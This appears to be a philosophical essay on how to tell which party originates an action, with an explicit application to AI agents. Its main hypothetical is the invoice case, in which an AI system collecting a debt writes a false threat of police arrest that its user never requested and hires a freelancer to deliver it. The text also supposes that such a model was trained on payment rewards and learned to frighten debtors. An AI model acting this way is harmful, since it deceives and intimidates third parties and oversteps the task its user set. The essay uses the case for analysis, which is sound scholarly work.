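# Who originates an action: criteria for autonomous agency and how they apply to AI systems

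## What it means to originate an action

The originator of an action is the party the action traces back to as its own, rather than one that passes it on or merely contributes to it. The question of who originated an action arises whenever several people, tools or programs contribute to one outcome, as when a clerk carries out a manager's order or software acts on a person's typed request. Philosophers have treated the question mostly as part of the study of action and free will, and lawyers as part of causation and complicity. It now also arises for AI systems that send messages, spend money and hire people.

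In an example from Aristotle's *Physics*, a man moves his hand, the hand moves a stick, and the stick moves a stone. Most people would say that the man moved the stone. Aristotle agreed, but he thought that the stick also moved it, in a less strict sense. His reasons were that the man moves the stick and not the reverse, and that the man could move the stone without the stick, whereas the stick moves nothing unless the man moves it.

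A foreman may have told the man to clear the path, and hunger may have driven him to take the job. Aristotle still treated the man as the originator because, unlike the stick and the hand, he does not move things only because something else is moving him. Aristotle argued that a series of things each moved by another cannot go back forever, since an endless series has no first member and so nothing to start it. It has to end in something that moves itself. He divided this self-mover into a part that imparts motion while staying unmoved and a part that receives it, and he noted that if a piece that only receives motion is cut off, the remainder will still move itself. For Aristotle, then, looking for the originator already led to asking which part of a thing is the source of motion.

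### Actions and mere happenings

A boulder that rolls downhill and hits a car does not perform an action, and neither does a sleeper whose arm jerks up because someone tickles it. Wittgenstein asked what more there is to raising an arm than the arm's going up. The most widely accepted answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, is that the agent's own mental states cause the movement.

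Donald Davidson did the most to establish this answer. In *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001), a collection whose main papers on the subject date from 1963 and 1971, he argued that a person is the agent of an event if there is some description of what he did under which he did it intentionally. A man who spills his coffee on purpose meets this criterion. So does a man who deliberately tips out a cup of coffee because he thinks it is tea. He didn't mean to spill coffee, but he did mean to tip out the cup, and the two are the same event. If someone jogs his arm and the coffee spills, the spilling is not his action.

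On Davidson's account, a movement is intentional because of two mental states, a favourable attitude to actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. These states must cause the action as well as make sense of it. Suppose Larry wants a haircut and a soda, and goes to a barber who also sells cream soda. Either desire would make the trip reasonable. But if he went for the haircut, only that desire explains the trip, and Davidson saw no way to account for the difference except that only that desire caused it. Philosophers call this view the standard theory of action. Later versions treat intentions as mental states distinct from beliefs and desires.

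Causation by the right mental states is not quite enough to make a movement an action. Davidson himself described a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope, and who is so unnerved by this wish that his grip loosens. The wish caused the movement, but the climber did not let go on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls such deviant causal chains the most serious and persistent problem for the theory. Harry Frankfurt concluded that philosophers had focused too much on what comes before an action. He thought a movement is an action when the agent guides it while it is happening.

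When a movement is someone's action, its results are also things that person did. Suppose a man moves his finger and thereby flips a switch, lights a room and alerts a prowler he did not know was there. He did all of these things, though he meant to do only some of them. Joel Feinberg called this the accordion effect because we can stretch the description of an act to include more and more of its results. Davidson considered it a mark of agency. When a batter hits a ball through a window, we say that the batter broke the window, not that the bat did, even though the bat's movement caused the breakage.

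The accordion effect, by which we describe an agent's action in terms of its consequences, is harder to apply when those consequences depend on a second person's action. In a footnote, Davidson considered a case in which Jones intentionally causes Smith to shoot Clifford intentionally. Jones certainly did not shoot Clifford, but Davidson thought we may or may not want to say that Jones killed him. Most disputes about who originated an action similarly involve one agent who causes another to act.

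### The agent as cause

Some critics of the standard theory object that it leaves out the agent. On their reading, desires cause a body to move, and the person is only the place where this happens. Chisholm (1964), in *Human Freedom and the Self*, used Aristotle's chain to defend a rival view, on which the agent itself causes the action.

Roderick Chisholm argued that when someone is responsible for an act, at least one event in it is caused by the agent and not by another event. If a man is responsible for a shooting, it was up to him whether to fire. It was not up to him if a second man forced his finger onto the trigger or hypnotised him. Chisholm saw no difference in principle if the man's own beliefs and desires forced him to fire, unless he was responsible for having them. He compared a desire that overcomes a weak will to a flood that breaks a badly built dam. But if nothing caused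 the shot, nobody would be responsible for it either. When a man moves a stone with a stick, the stick moves the stone, his hand moves the stick, muscles move the hand, and events in the brain set off the muscles. Chisholm held that the agent directly causes at least one of those brain events. He accepted that this makes each of us, in acting, "a prime mover unmoved".

If nothing took place in the agent to bring the brain event about, it is unclear how the agent's causing the event differs from the event just occurring. Chisholm replied that the difference is simply that in one case the agent caused it. He added that anyone who believes in causes faces the same problem, since it is no easier to say what "B caused A" adds to "B happened and then A happened".

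Davidson turned the worry into a dilemma about whether an agent's causing of a simple bodily movement is a further event, separate from the movement. If it is a further event and is itself an action, then the movement was not the basic action. If it is a further event but not an action, we are explaining action by a causing that nobody does, which is more obscure than what we started with. If there is no further event, then "the agent caused it" adds nothing to "the agent did it".

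Davidson seems to have the better of this exchange. Chisholm is right that causation between events is hard to define, but when a brick breaks a window, we can at least say what happened to the brick and look for a law that connects such blows with such breakages. Agent causation provides neither an event in the agent nor a law. This also makes it hard to apply to a new kind of candidate for agency. Under the standard theory, we can look for states that represent goals and means and that produce behaviour, whereas Chisholm offered no sign by which to recognise an unmoved mover from outside. Still, he noticed a problem that is easy to miss under the standard theory. A hypnotist could in principle plant the right desires in a man and let them cause the right movements, and it would still seem odd to trace the deed to the hypnotised man.

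Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have the kind of states the standard theory requires. Under Daniel Dennett's instrumentalism, it is appropriate to ascribe beliefs and goals wherever doing so yields successful predictions, so there is no obvious reason not to ascribe them to machines. Realists require a system to actually have the right internal states, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is far from obvious that artificial systems have them.

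### Causal models and the but-for test

Both theories start from one agent and that agent's own movements. With several contributors one needs a way to keep track of what depends on what, and a causal model does this. It is a set of variables with arrows that show which depend directly on which. For Aristotle's chain, let M stand for the man's decision to push, H for the hand, S for the stick and R for the stone, and let each be 1 if the thing happens or moves and 0 if not:

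M → H → S → R, with the rules H = M, S = H and R = S.

The man decides to push, so M and every variable after it are 1. An intervention sets one variable from outside and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If a bystander clamps the stick to the ground, S is 0 whatever the hand does, and the rule for the stone makes R 0 too. M and H stay at 1 because no arrow runs from the stick back to them. This is Aristotle's first reason in modern terms, that a change to the man changes the stick but not the other way around.

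Under the but-for test, which lawyers use to establish causation, a candidate is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. To apply the test in the model, one sets the candidate to 0 and reads off R. The stone stays put without the man's decision, and it also stays put without the stick's movement. Both candidates pass, so the test gives no reason to choose the man over the stick.

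Aristotle's second reason, that the man could do without the stick, calls for a different model. This one has an added arrow from H to R, so the stone moves if either the stick or the bare hand pushes it. The stone now moves even if the stick is clamped. Because of that one arrow, the stick fails the test, while the man still passes. The test is also well known to give wrong results when a backup cause is available. Moreover, the man heads the chain only because the model begins with him. If the model included the foreman who told him to clear the path, with an arrow from the foreman to M, the man would be a link like the others.

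### Four conditions

Since dependence alone does not single out one contributor, people fall back on further conditions. Four are in common use:

- Initiation: the action starts with this party and not with another causal contributor.
- Control: this party can steer or stop what the other contributors do, whether or not it uses that power.
- Non-substitutability: the action would not have occurred, or not in this form, with another party in the same place.
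- Acting at a distance: this party brings the outcome about through tools, people or programs that carry out the last steps.

An intermediary is a person, tool or program in the chain between the candidate and the outcome. Its principal is the party that directs it or on whose behalf it acts.

These conditions come from different literatures. Initiation comes from Chisholm and others in the free-will debate, and students of living systems use a weaker version, in which a cell counts as the source of its own behaviour. Control comes from action theory and is close to Frankfurt's idea of guidance. Criminal law deals with acting at a distance because people get others to commit crimes for them, and the but-for test leads naturally to the question of whether a replacement would have done the same. So different parties may meet different conditions. Even the man with the stick is a doubtful case.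 He initiates the movement, controls the stick and acts through it, but any passer-by with a stick would have moved the stone just as well. Still, hardly anyone would conclude that he did not move it.

### Responsibility, liability, consciousness and autonomy

Someone can originate an action without being morally responsible for it. A toddler who pushes a vase off a table originates the breakage but bears no moral responsibility for it. Chisholm argued that responsibility requires origination, but his argument does not imply that everyone who originates an action is responsible for it.

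Legal liability also differs from origination. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, recount the case of Jake Moffatt, who relied on wrong advice about bereavement fares from Air Canada's chatbot. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and awarded Moffatt C$812. It held the airline liable for any information its website provides, so liability did not depend on who or what came up with the advice.

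Consciousness is a separate question. Barandiaran and colleagues, whose 2009 account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, defined a minimal agent as a unified thing, distinct from its surroundings, that does something by itself in line with a goal. Bacteria meet this definition even though they have no mental picture of the goal. Because the researchers also required an agent to sustain itself by metabolism, they concluded that artificial systems lack even minimal agency. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) instead defined an autonomous agent as any system that keeps sensing and acting on the environment it belongs to, follows its own agenda, and by its actions changes what it will sense later. A thermostat meets this definition, but a payroll program does not, because it runs once and its output does not normally affect what it senses next.

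Franklin and Graesser also noted that "agent" can mean either one who acts or one who acts in another's place with permission. An estate agent is an agent in the second sense, acting for a principal. People often use "AI agent" in both senses at once, so the word "agent" is a poor guide to who originated an action.

Computer scientists and philosophers use "autonomous" differently. Computer scientists, as Medsker and Virmani point out, apply it to a system that carries out operations without a prompt at each step. Philosophers in Kant's tradition apply it to a rational being that governs itself by principles it has endorsed on reflection. A system can be autonomous in the engineers' sense for days and still only carry out what others built into it. Franklin and Graesser's definition allows for this, because a program's "own" agenda may be one that its designers gave it. Medsker and Virmani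 reasonably worry that describing a system's behaviour as autonomous draws attention away from the people who trained it, set its permissions and deployed it. They also treat any apparent decision by the system as the product of earlier human choices, a claim that needs more argument than they give it. Parents, schools and employers shape people's aims too, so if being shaped by others ruled out originating an action, few humans would originate any.

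### The invoice case

The four conditions can be applied to a hypothetical case. A client owes Dana 4,000 dollars on an overdue invoice, and she asks an AI system to get it paid. An orchestrator, a program that divides a task and assigns the parts, starts two sub-agents, programs that each carry out one part. One sub-agent looks up the debtor with a search tool, and the other writes a script for a telephone call. The orchestrator then hires a freelancer online, who calls the debtor and reads the script aloud. The script includes a false threat that the police will make an arrest unless the money arrives by Friday. Dana never asked for the threat, and nobody has contacted the police.

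The threat has several possible originators. Dana set everything in motion, but she wanted payment. The script-writing sub-agent produced the words, after the orchestrator gave it the job. The orchestrator also found a freelancer to make the call. The freelancer was the only one who spoke to the debtor, and he could have left the sentence out, whether or not he suspected that it was untrue. A company had earlier trained the model that wrote the script. One could also count the orchestrator and its sub-agents as a single AI system, but that would only shorten the list of candidates, not settle which of them originated the threat.

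The but-for test is of little help because too many participants pass it. Without Dana's request, there would have been no call. Without the orchestrator, no script would have been written; without the script-writer, the sentence would not exist; and without the freelancer, nobody would have read it out. The search tool also passes if it supplied the telephone number, yet no one would say that it threatened anybody.

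## Starting an action rather than passing it on

A clerk who posts a letter for his manager does not meet the condition of initiation, while the manager who thought of sending the letter usually does. Many parties fall somewhere in between because they supply only part of what gets an action going. Four versions of the condition differ in how much the party has to supply:

- No outside trigger: nothing outside the party sets it off at the time. A night watchman who does an extra round because he feels like it meets this version. If he goes because an alarm rang, he does not.
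- Own choice of means: the party settles how to bring a result about, even if someone else asked for the result. A plumber who comes to mend a leak decides which pipe to cut.
- Own choice of goal: the party settles which result to pursue, as the plumber did when he decided to set up his own firm.
- No outside source for its goals: the party's goals do not come from its upbringing, its training or anything else outside it.

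The list runs from weaker to stronger, but a party can meet a stronger version without meeting a weaker one. The plumber chooses how to do the job even though a phone call prompted him, while an alarm clock rings with nobody near it and chooses nothing. So the absence of an outside trigger is a poor test by itself. People spend much of the working day answering calls and requests, and their responses are still largely their own.

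### Goals with no outside source

Chisholm excused a man whose desires forced him to fire a gun, unless he was responsible for having those desires. Galen Strawson argued in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* that nobody can be responsible in that way. Nothing can be the cause of itself, he wrote, but to be truly responsible for our actions we would have to be the cause of ourselves, at least in certain crucial mental respects. The reason, according to a summary on the website Information Philosopher, is that people act as they do because of the way they are.

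Suppose Ruth gives money to a beggar because she is generous. To be responsible for her generosity, she must at some point have made herself generous on purpose. She would have done that for a reason, perhaps because she admired generous people. But she would then also have to be responsible for that admiration, which would require a still earlier choice, made for its own reason. This series never reaches a first choice, and nobody can make infinitely many choices. Chance doesn't help either, since a random event in her brain that made her generous would not be her doing. Strawson therefore held that his argument works whether or not earlier events and the laws of nature settle everything that happens, as determinists believe.

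Strawson's conclusion is about moral responsibility, but the same regress rules out goals with no outside source. If originating an action required such goals, nobody would ever have originated one. The criterion must be weaker if we want it to distinguish a man who devises a fraud from the postman who delivers his letters.

In *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Hartman considers the argument unsound and contends that common sense both supports and contradicts the demand for self-creation. For example, we may go easier on a cruel man once we hear about his childhood, yet we usually blame cruel people without asking how they became cruel.

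### The active source of an exchange

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed a weaker criterion that covers bacteria as well as people. A living thing and its surroundings constantly affect each other. They argue that an agent must be the active source of this exchange. They call this condition interactional asymmetry, and most of their discussion concerns what "active source" could mean.

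An agent might count as starting an action if it supplies the energy. By this criterion, a cell is active when it pumps ions through its membrane but not when it takes in water by osmosis. But a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind and makes only slight movements of its wings, and it still flies where it wants to go. A statistical criterion would instead require that changes inside the agent regularly come before changes outside it and predict them. This criterion has trouble distinguishing a person who dives off a cliff from one who falls off, because gravity and air affect both bodies in the same way except for a split second at the edge. Without a large sample of nearly identical dives and falls, the statistics would probably not reveal which of them was an action.

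Barandiaran and colleagues settled on the idea that an agent changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other. They wrote it as follows:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the agent and E the state of its environment. Q stands for all the conditions on how the two interact, and p for those the agent can change. The first two lines are symmetric, since the agent and the environment each change in a way that depends on both. The third line is asymmetric, since the agent's own state changes p during some period T.

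While the diver stands on the cliff, the solid ground under her feet is one of the conditions in Q. When she jumps, her leg muscles contract, which changes S, and her contact with the ground ends, which changes p. Gravity then causes nearly all of her motion. When someone falls because the edge crumbles, the environment changes p, so the third line does not apply. The bird meets the criterion because it changes how the wind pushes it by tilting its wings. An agent must make such changes systematically and repeatedly, but not necessarily all the time.

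The tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease is a hard case for the criterion of interactional asymmetry. The patient's own body produces the movement, so Barandiaran and colleagues count her as its active source, yet nobody would call the tremor an action. Because interactional asymmetry identifies only which side a movement comes from, and not whether it is an action, they added a requirement that the agent regulate its exchange with the environment according to a goal or norm of its own.

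In the invoice case, the orchestrator seems to meet the asymmetry condition when it hires the freelancer, because the hire lets the system speak by telephone, which it couldn't do before. It is less clear whether the sub-agent that wrote the script meets the condition, since it only returned text. Whether either program has norms of its own is a separate question. Barandiaran and colleagues allowed that something other than a living organism might meet all their conditions, but they didn't think it was enough for a machine's behaviour to be judged by an observer's or designer's standards.

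### Activity from within

In *Naturalising Agent Causation*, Potter and Mitchell (2022) try to keep Chisholm's idea that the agent itself is a cause, without his unmoved mover. They set out eight criteria that together would justify treating a whole organism as the cause of what it does. One is endogenous activity: the system must start its actions from within, at least to some degree. Outside events may influence what it does but must not determine it. If we could predict its behaviour from the state of its surroundings alone, it would be a stimulus-response machine.

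Animals provide plenty of evidence of such activity. Nearly all of them have central pattern generators, circuits of nerve cells that spontaneously produce the rhythms of walking, swimming or flying. People deprived of sensory input report hallucinations. Brain imaging suggests that a task typically adds only 1–2% to the background activity in the relevant areas, so a resting brain uses almost as much energy as a busy one. Potter and Mitchell concluded that information from outside adjusts a process that is already running. They added that this information is rarely enough to determine what to do, so animals probe their surroundings and try things out.

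A wound-up clock is a problem for the criterion of endogenous activity. Its spring drives the hands all week whatever happens in the room, so nobody could predict their position from the state of the room alone. Potter and Mitchell can exclude the clock because it fails other criteria on their list, such as having norms at the level of the whole agent. The opposite case, in which a highly active system merely reacts, is harder to deal with. A person's brain is active day and night, but she still blinks when someone blows in her eye. Endogenous activity is a property of the whole system, whereas initiation concerns a particular action, and an endogenously active animal doesn't initiate everything it does.

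A language model by itself computes only from when it receives text until it has produced a reply, so there is no process already running for the text to adjust. Engineers can change this by putting the model in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The output of each step then becomes part of the input to the next, and a single prompt can start hours of activity. The longer this goes on, the less the original prompt explains any one step. How much of the activity originates inside the system can be measured in several ways.

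### If a designer arranges the action

The criteria of interactional asymmetry and endogenous activity do not distinguish a person in whom a hypnotist has planted desires from anyone else. The victim's brain is still active, and the victim still changes the conditions of their interaction with the world. Two well-known arguments in the free-will debate start from such cases.

Derk Pereboom's four-case argument concerns a man called Plum who weighs his reasons and commits a murder. In the first version, neuroscientists manipulate his brain directly at the time. In the second, they programmed him at the beginning of his life so that he would decide on murder in these circumstances. In the third, his community rigorously trained him to reason in the way that leads him to murder. In the fourth, nobody has manipulated him, but his world is deterministic. Pereboom sees no relevant difference between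 each version and the next, so he concludes that if Plum is not responsible in the first, he is not responsible in the last.

Alfred Mele's zygote argument goes straight to the design. In the form that Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias gave it, a man called Danny lives in a deterministic world, finds a wallet, thinks about returning it and keeps the money. Manny does exactly the same after an exactly similar life. But the goddess Diana put together the atoms of the zygote from which Manny grew, because she had worked out that it would develop into a man who would steal that wallet thirty years later. Deery and Nahmias, in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, set out the reasoning in three steps:

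1. Manny does not act freely, because of the way Diana designed him.
2. As far as freedom is concerned, there is no difference in principle between Manny and Danny.
3. So Danny does not act freely either.

Those who think that freedom is compatible with determinism can deny either premise. John Martin Fischer denied that Diana's design deprives Manny of anything. In *Zygote Argument Remixed* he argued that if a couple conceive a child intending him to do a specific thing thirty years later, their intentions are irrelevant to whether he is responsible for doing it. According to Pereboom's *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, though, Fischer held that Plum is responsible if the neuroscientists only programmed him at the start, but not if they intervene directly when he makes his decision, because the process that produces it is then not his own.

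Fischer's position is plausible when the designers are parents, whose plans for their children usually fail, but less plausible for Diana, whose plan cannot fail. If she wanted the money stolen and built a man to steal it, it is natural to call the theft her idea.

### The cause with the strongest link

In 2017 Deery and Nahmias denied the other premise, that there is no difference between Manny and Danny. They defined the causal source of an event as the cause with the strongest link to it. Tierney and Glick point out in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood* that this definition combines two kinds of strength, which they call reliability and stability. To assess reliability, we hold the circumstances fixed, set the cause to different values, and see over how wide a range we can still predict the effect. To assess stability, we change the circumstances and see how often the link still holds.

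Danny would have kept the money in rain or snow, and whether the wallet was black or brown, but not if a police officer had suddenly appeared. His decision still has a more stable link to the theft than anything in the distant past, so he is the source of it. Manny's decision has an equally stable link to his own theft. But Diana could have foreseen the police officer and made Manny's zygote a little differently, so her decision has an even more stable link to Manny's theft. She is therefore the source of it, and Manny is not.

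To apply the test to the invoice case, suppose the developer who trained the script-writing model wants debtors to hear threats of arrest, watches what the system does, and corrects any deviation. In a second version, the developer only trained the model to write well and follow instructions, and has no plans for debtors.

We can assess reliability by comparing three settings for each candidate. The sub-agent can write a threat of arrest, a threat of a lawsuit or no threat, and each setting determines what the debtor hears. The same is true of what the scheming developer decides he wants. For the other developer, two of the three settings allow a prediction. Training the model as he did led to the threat, and training no model would have prevented it, but we can't predict what the model would have written if he had trained it somewhat differently.

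We can assess stability by comparing twenty sets of circumstances, including the actual one, that differ in details such as how Dana words her request, who the debtor is and how scrupulous the freelancer is. Suppose the sub-agent writes the threat in all twenty. In five, the freelancer leaves the sentence out or a filter on the hiring platform removes it, and in another, nobody answers the telephone, so the sub-agent's link holds in fourteen. The scheming developer's link holds in nineteen, because in those five he would hire another caller or reword the sentence. The other developer's training leads to the threat in only two, because the model usually writes a polite reminder.

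| Candidate | Settings that allow a prediction | Circumstances in which the link holds |
|---|---|---|
| Script-writing sub-agent | 3 of 3 | 14 of 20 |
| Developer who corrects any deviation | 3 of 3 | 19 of 20 |
| Developer who only trained the model generally | 2 of 3 | 2 of 20 |

The scheming developer scores the same as the sub-agent on reliability and higher on stability, so he is the source of the threat. The developer with no such plans scores lower than the sub-agent on both, so in that case the sub-agent is the source. Dana's request would also score about two out of twenty, for the same reason the general training does.

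These scores assess each link separately, as Deery and Nahmias do when they leave Diana out and assess Manny's decision. If we include the scheming developer when we test the sub-agent, he still scores higher than the sub-agent, but for a different reason. He restores the threat no matter what the sub-agent writes, so changing the sub-agent's text no longer changes what the debtor hears.

An earlier cause has the stronger link to a result only if it has another way to produce that result when the first way fails. In the example, if the developer can affect the debtor only through what the sub-agent writes, his link fails whenever the sub-agent's does, and also whenever the sub-agent writes something else. Diana does have another way, because she would have built a different zygote for different circumstances. On this account, a designer is the source of an action if he would have secured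 it despite obstacles, not merely because he came first.

### Objections to the strongest-link test

Tierney and Glick object that reliability and stability can favour different people. Suppose a mafia boss hires an assassin, who poisons his enemy's dinner. The assassin's decision has the more reliable link to the death, because she could have chosen another day or method and the enemy would still have died, whereas the boss could decide only whether to hire someone and whom. But the boss's decision has the more stable link. Because he is paying the assassin, she will do the job even if she has a cold, and if she fails, he can hire someone else. Deery and Nahmias do not say how to weigh reliability against stability.

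Tierney and Glick considered several repairs. If a source must come first on both counts, neither the boss nor the assassin is the source of the murder, although each would have been if they had acted alone. If coming first on one count is enough, both are sources. But then Manny is also a source, because he ties with Diana on reliability, and the difference between him and Danny disappears.

Another repair is to count the cause with the most stable link to the outcome as its source. Tierney and Glick reply with the example of a distracted driver who hits a pothole and crashes. The pothole might have led to a crash in more circumstances than the distraction would, which would make the pothole the source. The source could also be another person, such as a careful lorry driver nearby whose vehicle made the crash much worse. That driver might have a more stable link to the crash than the distracted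 driver, who was at fault.

Finally, being a source could be a matter of degree. The boss would be more of a source than the assassin, which seems reasonable. But Manny's decision is linked to his theft in the same way that Danny's is to his, so they would be sources to the same degree. The reply to the zygote argument would then fail again.

This is a serious problem for Deery and Nahmias's defence of free will, which needs Manny to be less free than Danny. It matters less for the question of who originated an action, because we can say that Diana was more of an originator than Manny without denying that he made a decision. The pothole case is more troubling, because a strong link evidently does not make something an agent. The test can at best compare candidates we already have other reasons to regard as agents, and the lorry driver case suggests it will sometimes rank even those wrongly.

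Defenders of manipulation arguments have also removed the manipulator's intentions by replacing the neuroscientists or Diana with a machine or force field that arose by chance and has the same effect on the victim. Deery and Nahmias answered that such an accident would not produce the theft across many circumstances, so Manny would be the source. That is probably true of most accidents, but a faulty batch of training data could make a model threaten debtors just as dependably as a scheming developer could. The test measures how dependable a cause is, and intention matters only because people who want a result tend to pursue it persistently.

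In their later paper, Deery and Nahmias questioned whether Diana is possible. They imagined 5,000 dominoes, the last of which is due to fall after 500 seconds and switch on a sign. Just as the first domino falls, a solar flare leaves the sun. Its radiation reaches the earth 500 seconds later and disables the switch. Since no information travels faster than light, nobody on earth could have known about the flare when the first domino fell, even in a deterministic world and with perfect knowledge of the laws of nature. Diana has the same problem because she has to predict events thirty years ahead.

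This shows that Diana could not be certain of the theft. But certainty probably doesn't matter so much, since anyone who thinks she deprives Manny of his freedom would be unlikely to change their mind if her plans succeeded only 99 times in 100. The limit on foresight also helps little with AI systems, because developers don't need to foresee what a model will do. They can test it beforehand, watch it at work and change it when it does something they don't want.

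### Prompts, schedules and standing instructions

A typed prompt triggers an AI system from outside and usually supplies the goal, but it often leaves the system to choose the means. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) discusses Coscientist, a language model connected to web search and laboratory equipment. A user told it to perform a Suzuki reaction, a standard chemical reaction, with the available reagents. The system wrote its own web search for the best conditions and later carried out the reaction in a real laboratory.

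In the invoice case, Dana's prompt likewise started the attempt to collect the debt, but she did not ask for a threat. The sub-agent chose the threat as a way to get her paid, so it is the better candidate for having initiated the threat. An intermediary can pass on a large action and still start a smaller one within it.

If Dana sets her system to check for unpaid invoices every Monday at nine, it needs no prompt on the day, but it still does not decide when to act. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) lists schedules among the outside triggers of most current systems, along with requests, events, commands and tool results. Once triggered, these systems can revise their plans and work for a long time. In Ferreira's view, however, they have not solved the "activation problem" of judging whether to act, ask, wait or deliberately do nothing, and when.

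Ferreira's example is a personal assistant that receives three signals within a short time. Important equipment at its user's workplace reports a serious fault, relatives send several messages about something at the children's school, and a health alert warns that the user has been still for hours. The assistant should report the fault at once, hold the health alert until a pause and summarise the messages later. If the messages were about one of the children being on the way to hospital, they should come first. The signals alone don't determine this order. Ferreira works for a company, Wyrde AI, and his paper is theoretical and reports no empirical results, so his claim about current systems is an informed observation.

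The activation problem shows how a standing instruction differs from a schedule. Suppose Dana tells her system to make sure that clients pay on time. The system detects that an invoice is three days late, finds that this client always pays within a week, and waits. It writes to him on the twelfth day. The late payment is an event outside the system, but it does not determine whether or when the system writes. If Dana could not have written the conditions down in advance, the decision to write on that day came more from the system than from her, although one could call it a more complicated trigger with the client's payment record as one of its conditions. The goal is still Dana's, and Ferreira would class the system as delegated because Dana can revoke its authority.

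In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) says that most publicly available language models lack initiative because engineers build them as passive systems that respond to requests. She sees no reason in principle why a machine could not start its own actions, and she expects more machines to do so as developers connect models to markets, military networks and infrastructure that the models monitor continuously.

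### Goals acquired in training

A model can also have a goal that nobody gave it in a prompt or instruction. Suppose the developer in the invoice case rewarded the model for scripts that were followed by payment, and the model developed a general tendency to frighten debtors. When the sub-agent writes the threat, it pursues a goal that Dana did not supply. The goal still came from outside, but given Strawson's regress, that cannot settle who originated the action. It matters more whether the developer wanted debtors to hear threats and would have made sure that they did. If not, the strongest-link test favours the sub-agent as the originator.

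Sekatskaya applies the manipulation arguments to AI systems differently. She holds that a change in a system is its own free development only if it comes from within and fits the system's existing values, preferences and capacity to reason. A change is not free if programmers override these from outside. This criterion sensibly excludes cases where a company rewrites the values of a model already in use, but it doesn't address where the model's first values came from. Manny's development also comes from within and fits his character, even though Diana chose that character.

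Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil require a closer connection between an action and the individual that performs it. They distinguish a system that can keep going by itself from one whose actions are authentic, meaning they reflect what that particular system has experienced and learned. What an agent can do depends on its environment, its repertoire of possible behaviour, and its accessible history (what it has learned and achieved), and its actions change all three.

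They accept that every autonomous system starts with goals from outside, from a programmer or from nature. But an agent also develops new goals while pursuing these. A capuchin monkey looking for food learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone, and may then try to crack open every object it finds. A single-celled organism is not authentic in this sense, because its reaction to light depends on its species rather than on anything it has learned. Barandiaran and colleagues, by contrast, treat a bacterium that swims towards food as a clear case of an agent.

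By this standard, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded in 2024 that language models were not yet agents, because developers prepared them for particular tasks, people decided what they should learn, and even the most independent systems needed an initial prompt. They were more favourable to the "generative agents" that Park and colleagues had placed in a simulated town in 2023. Each began with a paragraph describing its identity, remembered what happened to it and made plans on that basis. They thought these agents could count as genuine agents inside the simulation, although the agents sometimes retrieved the wrong memory or made events up.

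Requiring an agent to have a history of its own is reasonable, and it would help to distinguish an assistant that has dealt with Dana's clients for a year from a fresh copy of the same model. But it does not solve the problem of design, because Manny has thirty years of experience behind him when he finds the wallet, just as Danny does. The requirement also gives a different answer from the strongest-link test in the invoice case. The orchestrator started the script-writing sub-agent for this one job, so the sub-agent had no past to draw on beyond its training and instructions. If the developer had no plans for debtors, the sub-agent is the source of the threat under Deery and Nahmias's test, but van Lier and Muñoz-Gil would not regard it as an agent.

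## Measuring how much of an action comes from inside a system

A toy robot has a light sensor, a motor, and a memory node that is on if the robot recently found food. Each is either on or off. The motor has just turned on, and we want to know whether the light or the memory made the robot move. If both were on and either would have been enough, the but-for test can't settle the question, because removing just one of them would not have stopped the robot. *What caused what?* (Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for identifying which earlier states of the nodes caused a particular action at a particular moment, and how strongly.

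### Causal strength

The method reasons backwards from the action. We start by treating every combination of earlier states as equally likely. We then learn that the motor is on, and work out from the robot's wiring how much more likely this makes a particular earlier state. The causal strength α is the logarithm of that ratio:

α = log₂ [ π(x | y) / π(x) ]

Here y is the action and x is the earlier state of one or more nodes. π(x) is the probability of x before we know about the action, and π(x | y) is its probability once we know. If knowing the action makes x twice as likely, α is 1 bit, and if four times as likely, 2 bits. Albantakis and colleagues calculate α for every possible set of nodes and take the set with the highest value as the cause. If a set still scores as high after we drop a node from it, the smaller set is the cause. When an action involves several motors, they also subtract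 the information that the motors' states give about x when considered separately.

Suppose the robot moves only if the sensor and the memory are both on, and both were on. There are four combinations of earlier states, so the probability that both were on is 1/4 before we know that the motor turned on. Once we know, it is 1, since no other combination turns the motor on, and α is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. For the memory or the sensor alone, the probability rises from 1/2 to 1, which gives 1 bit. Since α is higher for the pair, the cause is the sensor and the memory together.

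Now suppose that either the sensor or the memory is enough to turn the motor on. Three of the four combinations do so, and the memory is on in two of them. Given that the motor is on, the probability that the memory was on rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so the memory's α is log₂ (4/3) = 0.415 bits. Suppose the robot moved in the dark with its memory on. The sensor was off, and the movement lowers the probability of that state from 1/2 to 1/3, so the sensor's α is negative. The memory is therefore the only direct cause of the movement, and it is entirely inside the robot.

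| When the robot moves | Earlier states | α, sensor | α, memory | α, both | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | Both on | 1 | 1 | 2 | Both together |
| At least one on | Both on | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.415 | Sensor or memory |
| At least one on | Only memory on | −0.585 | 0.415 | 0.415 | Memory |
| Both in the same state | Both on | 0 | 0 | 1 | Both together |

In the second row, the sensor and the memory tie. Albantakis and colleagues allow an action only one cause, so they leave undetermined which of the two it was. Other researchers, including Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, usually count both as causes. That seems more natural. If two people push a car and either could have moved it alone, we would say that they both moved it. In the last row, neither the light nor the memory by itself makes movement any more likely, but together they guarantee it, which makes it hard to say how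 much of the action came from inside.

### Agents that catch falling blocks

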